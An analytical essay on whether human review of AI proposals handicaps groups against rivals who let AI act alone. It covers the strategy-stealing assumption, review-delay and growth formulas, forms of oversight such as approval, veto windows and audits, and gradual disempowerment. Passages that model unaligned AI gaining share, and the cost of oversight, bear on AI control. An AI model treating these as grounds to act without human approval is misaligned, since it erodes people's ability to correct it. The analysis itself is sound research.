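# Human review time as a competitive handicap against rivals who delegate fully to AI

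## The strategy-stealing assumption and where human delay enters it

Human review of AI decisions means that people consider and approve what an AI system proposes before anyone acts on it. It is usually done for safety, since a person may catch a mistake or notice that the AI has misunderstood what its users want. But review takes time, and a rival with an equally good AI may choose to skip it. That rival then acts first whenever both sides see the same opportunity, and over many decisions it might end up with more of the money, technology and political power that shape the future.

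Suppose two groups of people, equal in number and wealth, each own a copy of the same AI, and both copies do what their owners want. One Monday, both AIs work out that disused power stations are selling for far less than they are worth. The Delegating group's AI doesn't need to ask anyone, so it buys one that day. The Reviewing group's AI writes up the case and waits while people read it and argue about it. They approve it the following Monday. That week is the review delay, the time by which human deliberation and approval postpone an action that the AI was ready to take. It is the only difference between the groups.

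### Ninety-nine coalitions against one

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), a forum post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, makes a well-known argument that seems to rule out a loss of this kind. He imagines a world in which people control 99% of all resources and an unaligned AI, one whose goals people do not share, controls the other 1%. The people are divided into 99 coalitions with 1% each. If every coalition can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, then all hundred competitors are in the same position and each should expect to finish with about 1% of the total, which leaves people with about 99%.

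Everything hangs on "as effectively". The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an equivalent one. (The name comes from game theory, where one proves that the second player in certain symmetric games has no guaranteed win by pointing out that the first player could have used the same winning strategy. Nobody steals anything.)

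Unlike an AI that wants paperclips, people do not yet know what they want in the long run, so they need to capture flexible influence, meaning resources or power whose final use they can decide later. Money is the easy case because, as Christiano remarks, an aligned AI can copy a money-making plan exactly, except that the proceeds go into a different account. A parliamentary manoeuvre that happens to favour one set of values is harder to copy.

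The argument is supposed to preserve each side's share of influence, its fraction of all the resources and power that shape the future. Christiano counts in shares because he thinks that what anyone can achieve in the very long run depends mostly on facts about distant stars, and that human decisions change the date of reaching them by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. On this view, a delay that held everyone up equally would make almost no difference to what can be achieved, but a delay on only one side could still change the shares.

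Jessica Taylor supplied the mathematics in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, every player submits an action and receives a nonnegative share, and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions simply swaps their shares. If a minority coalition has *m* players and the majority has at least *km*, the majority can form *k* blocks of *m* players. Each block can then choose its actions independently by the same policy as the minority, even if that policy is random. By symmetry, all *k* + 1 blocks expect the same share *x*. Their combined share cannot exceed 1, so (*k* + 1)*x* ≤ 1, and the minority can expect at most 1/(*k* + 1), which is 1% when *k* = 99.

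The theorem gives the majority only a share in proportion to its size, and Taylor warns that real players sit in different places and know different things, so it is not obvious what copying another player's policy would mean. More important for the two groups, her game leaves out timing, since everyone submits one action and the shares follow. To include the Reviewing group, the game must treat "buy now" and "buy next Monday" as different actions, and the group becomes a player that never picks "buy now". Symmetry guarantees that the group would do as well as its rival if it chose the same action, but it never matches a rival that buys now.

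### Eleven failures, and a missing twelfth

Christiano thinks the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to true to serve as a default, and he spends most of the post on ways it could fail.

| Failure | What breaks the symmetry | Christiano's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | People can build smart AIs but cannot make them pursue human goals | The most important |
| Value drift over generations | Descendants want different things from their ancestors | Historically the most obvious; worries him little |
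| Other alignment problems | Institutions with some kinds of goals work better than others | Real, but lesser |
| Human fragility | An AI can threaten the plagues and ruined ecosystems that only people fear | Extreme remedies would work |
| Persuasion as fragility | A rival can redirect an aligned AI by manipulating its user | Isolation helps, at a high cost |
| Asymmetric persuasion | Simple ideologies spread more easily than subtle values | More important than fragility |
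| Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority can threaten destruction and a majority cannot | Possibly a big deal; no strong view |
| Recklessness | Some agents do not mind risking the world | Not a big deal overall |
| Unity and coordination | AIs with explicit goals can combine more easily than people | Probably not a big problem |
| Simulations | Influence may also run through simulated civilisations | No obvious break |
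| Other preferences | People spend resources on things besides the long-run future | Probably small; not confident |

Review time is not on the list. It does not fit under AI alignment, even if an aligned AI that has to wait is a worse competitor than an unaligned one that does not, because both groups in the running example have the same AI and have solved alignment. Better engineering would not remove the Reviewing group's week of review unless it persuaded people that they no longer needed it. A commenter on the post does discuss speed, worrying that good outcomes may require making some momentous decisions early, but explicitly measures "early" by how much computation has gone before rather than by clock time.

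Recklessness is a closer match. An agent that does not care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous strategies that a careful agent cannot copy. The Delegating group is a little like that agent, since it gains speed by giving up a check. But the comparison fails when the AI is at least as good as its owners at spotting its own mistakes. Acting at once is then no more dangerous than waiting, so the Delegating group is not being reckless, yet the Reviewing group is still a week behind.

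Caution can put a player at a disadvantage even when it causes no delay. Wei Dai, who had argued with Christiano under the original post, showed this in a later thread, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, using a game between two players, A and B, in which at most one can win. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and a joint loss at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and may surrender, pass, or press a button that ends the game with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same options, and if both pass, each wins with probability one half. B would press, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 beats 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can therefore expect 1.8 from pressing, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering. Because A prefers B's victory to a joint loss, it surrenders, and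 B wins without either player pressing the button.

Wei Dai traces this to payoffs that do not add up to a constant, although Taylor's theorem requires that they do. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Dai had named as relying on the assumption, replied that once people have more or less completely solved alignment, the contest for long-run resources is mostly unit-sum, with a few notable exceptions. Another participant defended the assumption as a tool for asking what exactly breaks the symmetry in a given case and how much it matters. That seems the right way to apply it to the two groups. Their shares can still add up to 1, but the one-week delay breaks the symmetry between them.

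The last item in the table also resembles review delay. If the unaligned AI spends all of its 1% on influencing the future and people spend only a tenth of their 99%, the AI puts in 1 unit against 9.9 and should end up with about 9% of the influence (Christiano rounds it to 10%). People in this case give up influence for other things they value. The Reviewing group makes a similar trade, but it gives up time. Christiano regards the spending gap as a one-time advantage that a majority might even recover, for instance by taxing savers. A review delay recurs with every decision, and whether it also amounts to a one-time loss depends on how waiting affects the growth of the group's resources.

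The comparison with spending also suggests that the delay might not break the assumption, which requires only that an equivalent strategy exists. People in the Reviewing group could tell their AI to stop asking, though they prefer not to. But the assumption is about flexible influence, which people must still be able to direct later. If dropping review makes them less likely to stay in charge of what their AI acquires, then acting at once is not an equivalent strategy, because some of the gains are no longer theirs to use. The dispute therefore depends on how much control review gives people. Wei Dai and Christiano were already arguing in 2019 about how much an AI can do without its user's approval and remain under that user's control.

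### Finding a strategy and acting on it

In Christiano's account, an aligned AI "steals" a strategy by using whatever procedure its rival used to find one, and it finds one just as good. The word "stealing" suggests watching a rival and copying what works, which would make the watching the obvious source of delay. Wei Dai raised a version of this worry under the original post: the unaligned AI might pursue a plan that the aligned AI cannot observe or understand. Christiano replied that he was not imagining literal observation and copying. He thinks the aligned AI can at least look for a plan useful for a wide variety of long-term goals. Wei Dai suggested that "strategy matching" would be a better name.

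This departs from Taylor's proof, in which the majority has to know the minority's policy before it can use it. It also changes what a group can gain by spying. Imagine that the Reviewing group could read every file its rival possessed. On Monday morning it would learn that power stations are cheap, which its own AI had just told it. Imagine instead that the Delegating group kept everything perfectly secret. The Reviewing group would lose nothing, for the same reason. In both cases it buys its power station the following Monday, because the wait lies between the AI's proposal and the action, after the AI has finished looking for a strategy. (Spying in the other direction could hurt. A proposal that lies on a desk for a week is one that a rival can read and act on, so leaks may raise the cost of the delay without making it any longer.)

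An imitation lag is the time between one group's use of a strategy and another group's use of an equivalent one, whatever the cause. The second group may have been slow to notice the opportunity, work out a plan, approve it or carry it out. Balzano and Giachetti (2026) reviewed a literature on business competition that treats the speed with which firms imitate one another as a key source of "fast-mover advantages". Firms usually lag for several reasons at once. In the running example, the AIs notice, plan and execute equally fast, so the week-long imitation lag is entirely review delay.

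The harm from a lag depends partly on what the leader can do with the lead. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a study of early leads in artificial general intelligence, separates temporary first-mover gains from advantages that reinforce themselves. In the power station example, if hundreds are for sale at the same price, the Reviewing group has lost a week's income from one of them. If only one is for sale, and its owner can use the electricity to run more AIs and find the next bargain sooner, approval the following Monday comes too late to be worth anything.

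### Why obedience does not settle the matter

Both groups' AIs have what Christiano calls intent alignment. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* he counts an AI as aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do", and he gave the same account in an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021). Because the definition concerns what the AI is trying to do, an aligned AI may still misjudge what its operator wants, as a well-meaning human assistant might. The definition also doesn't settle whether the AI should ask before it acts. Even a corrigible AI, one that keeps its user informed and able to correct it or shut it down, doesn't have to wait for approval of every step.

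So the two groups keep competing even when every AI is obedient. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why that could matter for people in general. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to run. That dependence weakens as AI takes over the work, and competition speeds up the change. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a "significant competitive disadvantage", perhaps to the point of becoming uncompetitive. They see the same pressure on states that rely on people for defence or regulation while others give more power to AI. Civilisation as a whole can drift away from what people want even while each AI follows its instructions.

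If the Reviewing group keeps its week of deliberation and shrinks, the group that deliberates less ends up shaping more of the future. If it drops the week to keep pace, neither group deliberates. Either way, people have considered less of what happens, even though every AI obeyed its user.

Kulveit and colleagues do not quantify the disadvantage, and they derive it from AI decisions being both better and faster than human ones. A firm whose managers overrule a superior AI loses through bad choices, while one whose managers approve everything after a week loses only time, which is the handicap the running example isolates. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that many of them, including Kulveit and colleagues', assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled, the pressure to stop reviewing would probably ease as well. A week's wait matters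 a good deal when a group's resources double every month, but very little when they double every twenty years.

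## What counts as a review delay

A week passes between the Reviewing group's proposal to buy power stations and the purchase, but nobody spends the whole week considering it. The proposal may sit in an inbox for much of that time. How much the delay handicaps the group depends on what happens during the week and whether the purchase could have gone through on the first Monday without review.

### Measuring the delay

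Review delay is the gap between two dates: the date on which a group acts, and the date on which the same group with the same AI would have acted if nobody had needed to approve anything. The AI may be ready before that second date, because an action can depend on other things as well. Suppose that the AI is ready at time *p*, that people take a time *r* to approve, and that something else the action needs, such as a permit or a signature, arrives at time *q*. Without review the group acts at the later of *p* and *q*. With review it acts at the later of *p* + *r* and *q*. So:

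review delay = max(*p* + *r*, *q*) − max(*p*, *q*)

The delay from review can be shorter than the time people spend reviewing, but never longer. If the seller of the power station can sign on the first Monday, the delay is the full seven days. If the seller is away until Thursday, the group would have waited three days anyway, so review adds only four. If the seller needs ten days, the seven-day review adds no delay.

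A refusal doesn't count as a delay, and neither does losing the opportunity during review, because in both cases the action never happens. A request for changes adds another round of review to *r*.

This definition compares a group with itself, so its rival's speed is irrelevant. It also assumes that a group can add or remove review without changing the AI. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) defend that assumption, arguing that developers can choose how far an agent acts without its user, regardless of the agent's capabilities. They describe one agent at five levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools and request for a report on the economics of generative AI. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent helps when called. At the highest, the user can only read the agent's logs and press an off-switch.

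### What fills the week

In the running example, suppose the AI sends its proposal on Monday and nobody opens it until Wednesday. One member of the group spends Wednesday finding out exactly what is for sale and who would pay to remove the asbestos. On Thursday she and a colleague argue about whether the group should own such a thing at all. By Friday they are in favour, but the rules require a third signature, and the third member is travelling until Monday. The proposal has spent two days in a queue, one day with someone trying to understand it, one day under deliberation and three days waiting for agreement.

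Waiting in the queue, reading, and reaching agreement are worth distinguishing because these delays have different causes. A second reader would shorten the queue but would not make the first one read faster. A fourth person with a vote would probably slow agreement.

Researchers have studied the queue most closely among people who supervise drones. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found that a drone might wait for its operator because the operator is busy with another drone, is still working on this one's problem, or has not noticed the problem. When they added these waits to a simulation, the predicted number of drones one person could supervise fell by up to 67%, and unnoticed problems caused the most waiting. Even when the drones ran themselves and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the prediction fell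 by 36%. Part of a queue may therefore build up before anyone knows it exists. The effect is probably weaker for written proposals, since a message in an inbox is easier to spot than a drone that has drifted slightly off course.

Understanding what an AI is doing can take a long time even when the reviewer starts at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what a supervisor has to do while also trying to get some work out of the agent: give permission, check accuracy, judge whether each step is safe, foresee its consequences, and keep track of a large and mixed stream of information. A better AI won't necessarily shorten this work, and its plans may well be harder to follow.

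Perhaps reviewers don't have to understand the reasons for a plan. In the comments on Christiano's strategy-stealing post, riceissa distinguishes understandable plans, whose reasons a person can grasp, from merely evaluable ones, whose reasons a person can check by following some procedure with AI assistants. Wei Dai adds that the procedure might return a score without giving anyone an overall understanding of the plan. A group that accepts scores can skip some of the reading, but it then has to trust the procedure.

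### Latency and throughput

Latency is how long one decision waits, and throughput is how many decisions people can handle in a day. A board that meets once a month and clears a thousand proposals at each meeting has high throughput, but a proposal waits about two weeks on average for the next meeting. A duty officer who spends five minutes on each proposal has low latency when few arrive, but she could not keep up with three hundred a day, because reviewing them would take twenty-five hours.

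*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, defines the review workload as *W* = *V* × *L*, where *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a given period and *L* is the time a reviewer needs for each. Reviewers keep up as long as *W* stays below their capacity *C*. Suppose an AI makes forty proposals a day and each takes fifteen minutes to review, for a total of ten hours of work. Two reviewers with four hours each can do only eight hours of it, so eight proposals are left over every day. After twenty working days, the backlog is 160 proposals, or forty hours of work, and a new proposal waits five working days for a fifteen-minute review.

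Spare review capacity can run out quickly. If capacity stays fixed, a group with *s* times the capacity it needs today will run out after ln *s* / ln(1 + *g*) years, where *g* is the yearly growth of the workload. *Flow-by-Flow* splits that growth into two factors, 1 + *g* = (1 + *g_V*)(1 + *g_L*), because the number of proposals (*g_V*) and the time needed to review each one (*g_L*) may both grow. If a group has twice the capacity it needs, and each year the number of proposals grows by 50% and the review time per proposal by 20%, its workload grows by 80% a year and its spare capacity is gone in about fourteen months.

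Managers can measure both quantities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking the age of the approval queue, which measures latency, and approvals per hour, which measures throughput. It also recommends planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. When the load exceeds capacity, it says a group can make proposals wait, pause its less important agents or hire more reviewers. Reviewers may be tempted to read less carefully instead, which keeps both measures healthy but lets the planted errors through. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviews can get worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure.

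Latency can also reduce throughput. Cummings and Mitchell start from an older formula for the number of drones one person can handle, *NT*/*IT* + 1, where *NT* is how long a drone can run unattended and *IT* is how long the operator needs to correct a problem. If a drone runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can handle ten. Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time *WT* to the denominator, which gives *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1. If each drone also waits two minutes, one person can handle only four. This matters for AI only if the AI is stuck while it waits, as a drone in trouble is, because an AI that can work on something else loses much less.

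### The critical path

A project's critical path is the chain of steps that sets how long it takes. A delay anywhere else does not postpone the result.

Suppose the Reviewing group wants to build a factory, which takes nine months. In the third month its AI proposes a product line for the factory, and people spend a week reviewing it. The machines for that product need not arrive until the end of construction, so the review does not delay the opening. If people instead spend a week deciding whether to break ground, the factory opens a week later.

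In the formula above, the construction work sets *q*, the earliest date the group could have acted on the product line. People could have spent months on the decision, or made a dozen such decisions in a row at a week each, without delaying anything, provided they started early enough. If the AI raises the question only on the day the factory is finished, the same week of review delays the product line by a week. A group that wants to use its waiting time therefore needs an AI that raises such questions early.

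Review can also start to cause delay when other work gets faster. If machines could build the factory in two days, a week-long review of the product line that began on the first day would delay production by five days. The review would take no longer than before, but construction would now finish first. Speeding up other work without speeding up review tends to have this effect.

Whether review counts as a delay also depends on which event the group cares about. Suppose the group reserves a power station by signing for it, and the paperwork then takes a month. A week of review before signing delays completion by a week, and the group may lose the station to another buyer. After signing, the group can take its time reviewing its plans for the site.

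### Four forms of oversight

The Reviewing group approves each action, but there are other ways to oversee an AI, and people sometimes argue about "human oversight" without agreeing on which they mean. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a proposal for AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) thinks most such disputes are about whether a person approves every action or sets limits in advance and supervises what happens within those limits. Distinguishing four forms of oversight helps in counting delays.

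| Form of oversight | When people decide | What it adds to the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | After the AI proposes and before it acts | Queue, understanding, deliberation and agreement, every time |
| Prior authorisation | Before the AI has a particular action in mind | Nothing for actions inside the approved class; all four parts for the rest |
| Veto window | While a fixed period runs | The length of the window, however quickly people read |
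| Audit afterwards | After the AI has acted | Nothing, though corrections come late |

When each action needs approval, the wait can grow without limit, because nothing happens until someone says yes. Ghanem would deliberately lengthen it by having the reviewer form a judgement before seeing what the machine recommends. That should make the judgement more independent, but people then repeat some of the AI's work. He also accepts that individual approval is unavailable when a decision is due sooner than a competent review could be finished.

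Prior authorisation moves the four parts to an earlier date. The Reviewing group might spend a week agreeing that its AI may buy any disused power station below a certain price, after which the AI can make each such purchase immediately. *Agent-Native Applications* describes similar software, in which developers list the actions that always need review and the agents do routine work without asking. The component that coordinates the agents can also trigger a review when costs build up or behaviour looks unusual, so some delays would still be hard to predict.

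A veto window sets a maximum delay, and usually a minimum too. If people have 24 hours to object, each purchase waits 24 hours even if they were happy with it after five minutes, unless the rules let them release it early. When the backlog is longer than a day, proposals go ahead unread instead of waiting longer. Ghanem's scheme includes a live veto, which adds no delay because it lets a person halt an action that has already begun.

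In an after-the-fact audit, the AI acts first and people check its work later. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026), for example, compares three versions of a system that recognises when someone takes medicine and logs it. The first waits for the user to confirm before it records anything, the second records at once and offers an undo button, and the third does the whole routine by itself. The undo button removes the wait, but a wrong entry stays in the log until the user notices it, which is tolerable when undoing is easy. Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important criterion for letting a machine act alone, which makes logging medicine a much better candidate than running a power station.

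Versions of three of these forms appear on a scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At one level the computer acts if a person approves, at the next it allows a limited time for a veto, and at the one after that it acts and then informs the person. Prior authorisation has no level of its own, perhaps because it is a way of deciding which level applies to which action. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which reproduces the scale, criticises it for treating more automation as less human control. It argues that designers should aim for a lot of both, which prior authorisation at least attempts.

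### Slowness from other causes

A simple test separates review delay from other kinds of slowness: take away the need for human approval and see whether the wait disappears.

Delays from making an AI aligned don't count as review delays, because they remain even when no human reviews the AI's work. A developer may need extra months of training to get an AI that tries to do what its user wants, and that AI may run more slowly because it double-checks its work.

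Learning a rival's technology takes time as well. If the Reviewing group needs six months to work out how its rival makes a chip, and its board then takes two weeks to approve production, its imitation lag is six and a half months, but only the two weeks are review delay.

People might need a very long time, perhaps generations, to work out their ultimate values. If their AI couldn't buy anything until they finished, they would have no hope of competing. But they can gather flexible influence first and decide later what to use it for. When Wei Dai pressed Christiano on what he meant by a user's short-term preferences, Christiano gave the example "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control". Questions about ultimate values therefore usually cause no delay. The exception is when an action would rule out some future that people might later want, and any time spent on these questions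 before such an action counts as deliberation like any other.

### Hard cases

A person who approves every proposal within a second has almost no handicap as measured by review delay. If she sleeps, a proposal that arrives at midnight may still wait until morning, so the queue can last longer than the other three parts. But she probably isn't reviewing anything. According to Ghanem, an operator who never overrides a machine that is known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". Feng and colleagues raise the same worry about "rubber stamping" by users whose only job is to approve. In practice, her group belongs with the Delegating group, although on paper it has a reviewer. It would be different if she could answer in a second because she had already thought carefully about proposals of that type, which would amount to prior authorisation.

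If an AI predicts whether its user would approve and acts on the prediction, nobody waits, so there is no review delay. A group that uses such an AI is a Delegating group even if the predictions are perfect. In a comment, Riceissa distinguishes between a person who actually does the reflecting and an AI that predicts where the reflecting would lead. The definition should leave open whether the prediction is an acceptable substitute. In practice, the AI might ask when it is unsure. If it asks about one purchase in fifty and each answer takes a week, the average delay is a little over three hours, which is misleading because forty-nine purchases don't wait at all and one waits a week. If the AI is unsure mainly about the most valuable opportunities, the average greatly understates the damage.

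A board that reviews goals but never actions causes a delay when it first sets the goals, if the AI could otherwise have started, and again whenever it changes them. It causes no delay in between, because it has in effect authorised a very wide class of actions in advance. For any single purchase, its group counts as a Delegating group, though people there still have some control. Ghanem thinks people must still decide what a system is for, answer for what it does and be able to stop it, and he notes that none of these functions requires anyone to approve individual actions.

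The last case is a Delegating group whose AI thinks for a week before it buys. The review delay is zero because the AI was not ready to act sooner. If the Reviewing group's AI also needs a week and its people then need another, that group buys after two weeks and has a review delay of one week. It could shorten the delay by showing its people the AI's drafts as they appear. If they had decided by the time the AI finished, both groups would buy on the same day, even though the Reviewing group's people had spent a week deliberating.

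## How much influence a delay costs at different growth rates

The influence a group loses by waiting a week for human review depends on how much its rival's resources grow during that week, and on whether the wait happens once or with every decision. The formulas and shares given here are original calculations, not published results. They assume that the two groups each start with half of all resources, that influence is proportional to resources, and that the groups differ only in whether they wait.

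### One delay

Suppose both AIs propose the same investment programme on the same Monday, and the programme needs approval only at the start. Once it is running, it doubles a group's resources in a doubling time *T*. The Delegating group begins at once, and the Reviewing group begins after a review delay *d*. From then on, the Reviewing group always has what its rival had a time *d* earlier. Its resources are therefore the rival's multiplied by

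2^(−*d*/*T*)

and a group that would otherwise have held a share *s* ends up with

*s* × 2^(−*d*/*T*) / (*s* × 2^(−*d*/*T*) + 1 − *s*)

For a group that starts with 50%, the formula gives these shares:

| Review delay | Resources double in 20 years | In a year | In a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 49.998% | 49.95% | 49.4% |
| One week | 49.98% | 49.7% | 46.0% |
| One month | 49.9% | 48.6% | 33.3% |

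When the delay *d* is much shorter than the doubling time *T*, such a group loses about 17 × *d*/*T* percentage points. If doubling takes a year, a one-week delay is about a fiftieth of the doubling time, so the group loses about a third of a point.

The loss doesn't grow after the delay ends. A group that waits a month while resources double monthly ends up with half as much as its rival, and that ratio holds as long as both keep doubling monthly. Wei Dai objected in a comment on Christiano's post that even a one-time advantage for unaligned AIs could cost people much of the universe's potential value. For a single review delay, that objection is strong only in the last column.

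Delay is even less risky when humans start with a large majority of resources. In Christiano's scenario, if all 99 human coalitions wait a month while the unaligned AI doubles its resources, the AI's share rises from 1% to about 2%.

### A wait in every cycle

Most groups make more than one decision. If people can review the next purchase while machines are still carrying out the last one, only the first review delays the group. But the AI may need to see how one power station performs before it can propose another, or the group may need the income from the first to pay for the second. In that case, review adds a delay to every cycle.

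Let *c* be the machine time in each cycle and *h* the human time. The Delegating group finishes a cycle in *c* and the Reviewing group in *c* + *h*. If a cycle multiplies both groups' resources by the same factor, the Reviewing group grows at *c*/(*c* + *h*) of its rival's rate. By the time the rival has doubled *n* times, the Reviewing group's resources are the rival's multiplied by

2^(−*nh*/(*c* + *h*))

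| Human time per cycle | Growth rate compared with rival's | Share after 5 rival doublings | Share after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of machine time | 99% | 49.1% | 48.3% |
| 10% of machine time | 91% | 42.2% | 34.7% |
| Equal to machine time | 50% | 15.0% | 3.0% |
| Ten times machine time | 9% | 4.1% | 0.2% |

The doubling time drops out of the formula, so how much the Reviewing group loses each time its rival doubles depends only on the ratio of human to machine time. The doubling time still determines how soon that loss occurs. At today's growth rates, ten doublings take more than two centuries.

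Repeated review delays can overturn even a 99% majority. If human review takes as long as the machines' work, the side that reviews takes twice as long to double its influence. The unaligned AI in Christiano's example, which starts with 1% of influence, would then hold 24% after ten of its own doublings and 91% after twenty.

A single doubling may also require several approvals in a row. If resources double in a year and four one-week approvals fall on the critical path, the Reviewing group needs a year and four weeks to double. After its rival has doubled ten times, the Reviewing group has 38% of the total.

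Faster machines make the problem worse. If machine time falls from nine weeks to one while review still takes a week, the Reviewing group goes from 90% of its rival's growth rate to 50%. Its own cycle becomes five times faster, shrinking from ten weeks to two, but its rival's becomes nine times faster. Even with infinitely fast machines, the Reviewing group would complete only one cycle per week.

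### A queue that never clears

So far each wait has had a fixed length. Now suppose the AI makes *a* proposals a day and people can review only *r* of them, where *r* is smaller than *a*. After *t* days there are (*a* − *r*)*t* proposals in the queue. People clear *r* a day, so a new proposal waits

(*a*/*r* − 1)*t*

In the earlier example, forty proposals arrive each day and the reviewers can handle thirty-two, so after a working year of 250 days, a new proposal waits more than sixty working days for review.

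A proposal made on day *u* gets its answer on day (*a*/*r*)*u*, so on day *t* people are approving what the AI proposed on day (*r*/*a*)*t*. If the group grows only as fast as it approves proposals, it grows at *r*/*a* of its rival's rate. With enough reviewers for thirty-two of every forty proposals, it grows at 80% of the rival's rate and has a 20% share after the rival has doubled ten times.

That probably overstates the loss, because reviewers can choose which proposals to read. If the eight least promising of each day's forty proposals are nearly worthless, the group loses almost nothing by skipping them. But the AI may make more proposals as the group gets richer. If the number of reviewers stays the same, they still approve the same number of projects each day, and growth stops being exponential unless each approval covers a larger sum.

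### Growth that speeds up

The formulas so far assume a constant doubling time. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers growth that gets faster as an economy gets bigger. The idea is that once AI and robots can do people's work, an economy can spend its output on making more workers, and more workers make more output. Forethought uses the equation

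*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

in which *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so an economy of twice the size grows twice as fast. The denominator eventually reaches zero and output becomes infinite, which can't happen, so the equation describes an economy only until it runs into some limit.

Suppose each group follows this equation independently, and the Reviewing group starts a time *d* late. When the Delegating group has a time *τ* left before its output would become infinite, the Reviewing group has *τ*/(*τ* + *d*) of its rival's output. After a single one-month delay at the start, the Reviewing group's share of the two groups' combined output falls from 49.8% with ten years left to 48% with one year left and 33.3% with one month left.

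Forethought lists several reasons a leader might fail to pull away like this. Countries that trade grow together as a bloc, so one country could outgrow all the others only if it started with more than half of world output. No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would hurt at first. Countries that are behind can also copy what the leader worked hard to discover. Forethought finds copying the most convincing of these objections, and thinks a leader could prevent it only with a large, well-coordinated effort.

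Copying helps the Reviewing group less than it helps an ordinary laggard, because the Reviewing group's AI has already made the same discoveries and the delay comes afterwards, from human review. The group may still gain something from watching its rivals, since people who have seen a rival's power station make money will probably approve the next one sooner.

Forethought points out that even a very large lead could be temporary, because a leader that reaches the limits of technology will stop growing while others catch up. The leader could make its lead permanent by taking unclaimed resources before others do, above all the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. A late start would therefore not reduce the Reviewing group's long-run influence if each side had its own territory to fill, but would reduce it greatly if both were racing for the same territory.

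In one example from the same post, a month of review would decide whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought imagines a company that starts with $1 trillion of physical capital, while other owners have about $400 trillion, and has nine months before rivals match its AI. If the company's capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion in that time. If it spent the first month on review, it would have eight doublings and reach $256 trillion, well short of the others' $400 trillion. Forethought would bet against monthly doubling right after AI learns to do all human cognitive work, but according to a later note, the scenario is more plausible if AI software has improved very rapidly first.

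### How fast an AI-run economy might grow

The world economy today is close to the 20-year column of the first table. In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). An economy growing at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is 23 years at 3.1% and 21 years at 3.4%. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) had forecast 3.2% for 2027, and the IMF raised that figure largely because of investment in AI infrastructure.

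*Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), defines explosive growth as the world economy growing by at least 30% a year, a rate at which it doubles every 2.6 years. Income per head in the richest countries has grown by only about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. But growth rates have risen a great deal over the past 10,000 years, and the report takes seriously the theory that more output supports more people and ideas, which then produce more output.

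Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built a growth model called GATE, which links spending on chips and research to the share of work that AI can do. The sceptical podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* notes that GATE's default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. That date looks badly wrong, since 2027 is less than three months away and the IMF expects 3.4%. The mechanism could still be right. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* explains that AI labour is much easier to accumulate than human labour, and that this drives explosive growth in a wide range of standard models.

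*GATE* (2025), the paper that describes the model, acknowledges that the model leaves out some bottlenecks, including regulations that might reserve certain jobs, such as judging, for people. Such a rule would impose review on everyone, so it would slow the whole economy without putting the Reviewing group at a disadvantage.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates how quickly robots could build more robots once AI can do the thinking. It starts from American manufacturing, which uses about twice as much physical capital as the value it adds in a year. At that rate, factories would need about two years to reproduce themselves, and Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to cut this to roughly one. They also estimate that a humanoid robot might cost $100,000 and earn $240,000 a year working day and night, so it could pay for itself in five months. Building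 new factories quickly would raise the cost and cheap AI labour would lower it, so they again estimate about a year or less. They present this as a rough research note, and one passage in the appendix suggests a few years instead.

Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of a year applies only to the start. They expect robots to double in number between one and five times before their growth rate doubles, based on how costs have fallen in other industries as production grew. They take an upper limit on the growth rate from biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which suggests that machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

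Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar starting figure using a different method. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could expand if machines supplied all the labour. With 2017 production methods and no new inventions, physical output would double about once a year. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, because extra factories would have no one to staff them. If machines could staff them, it would be worth reinvesting far more. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

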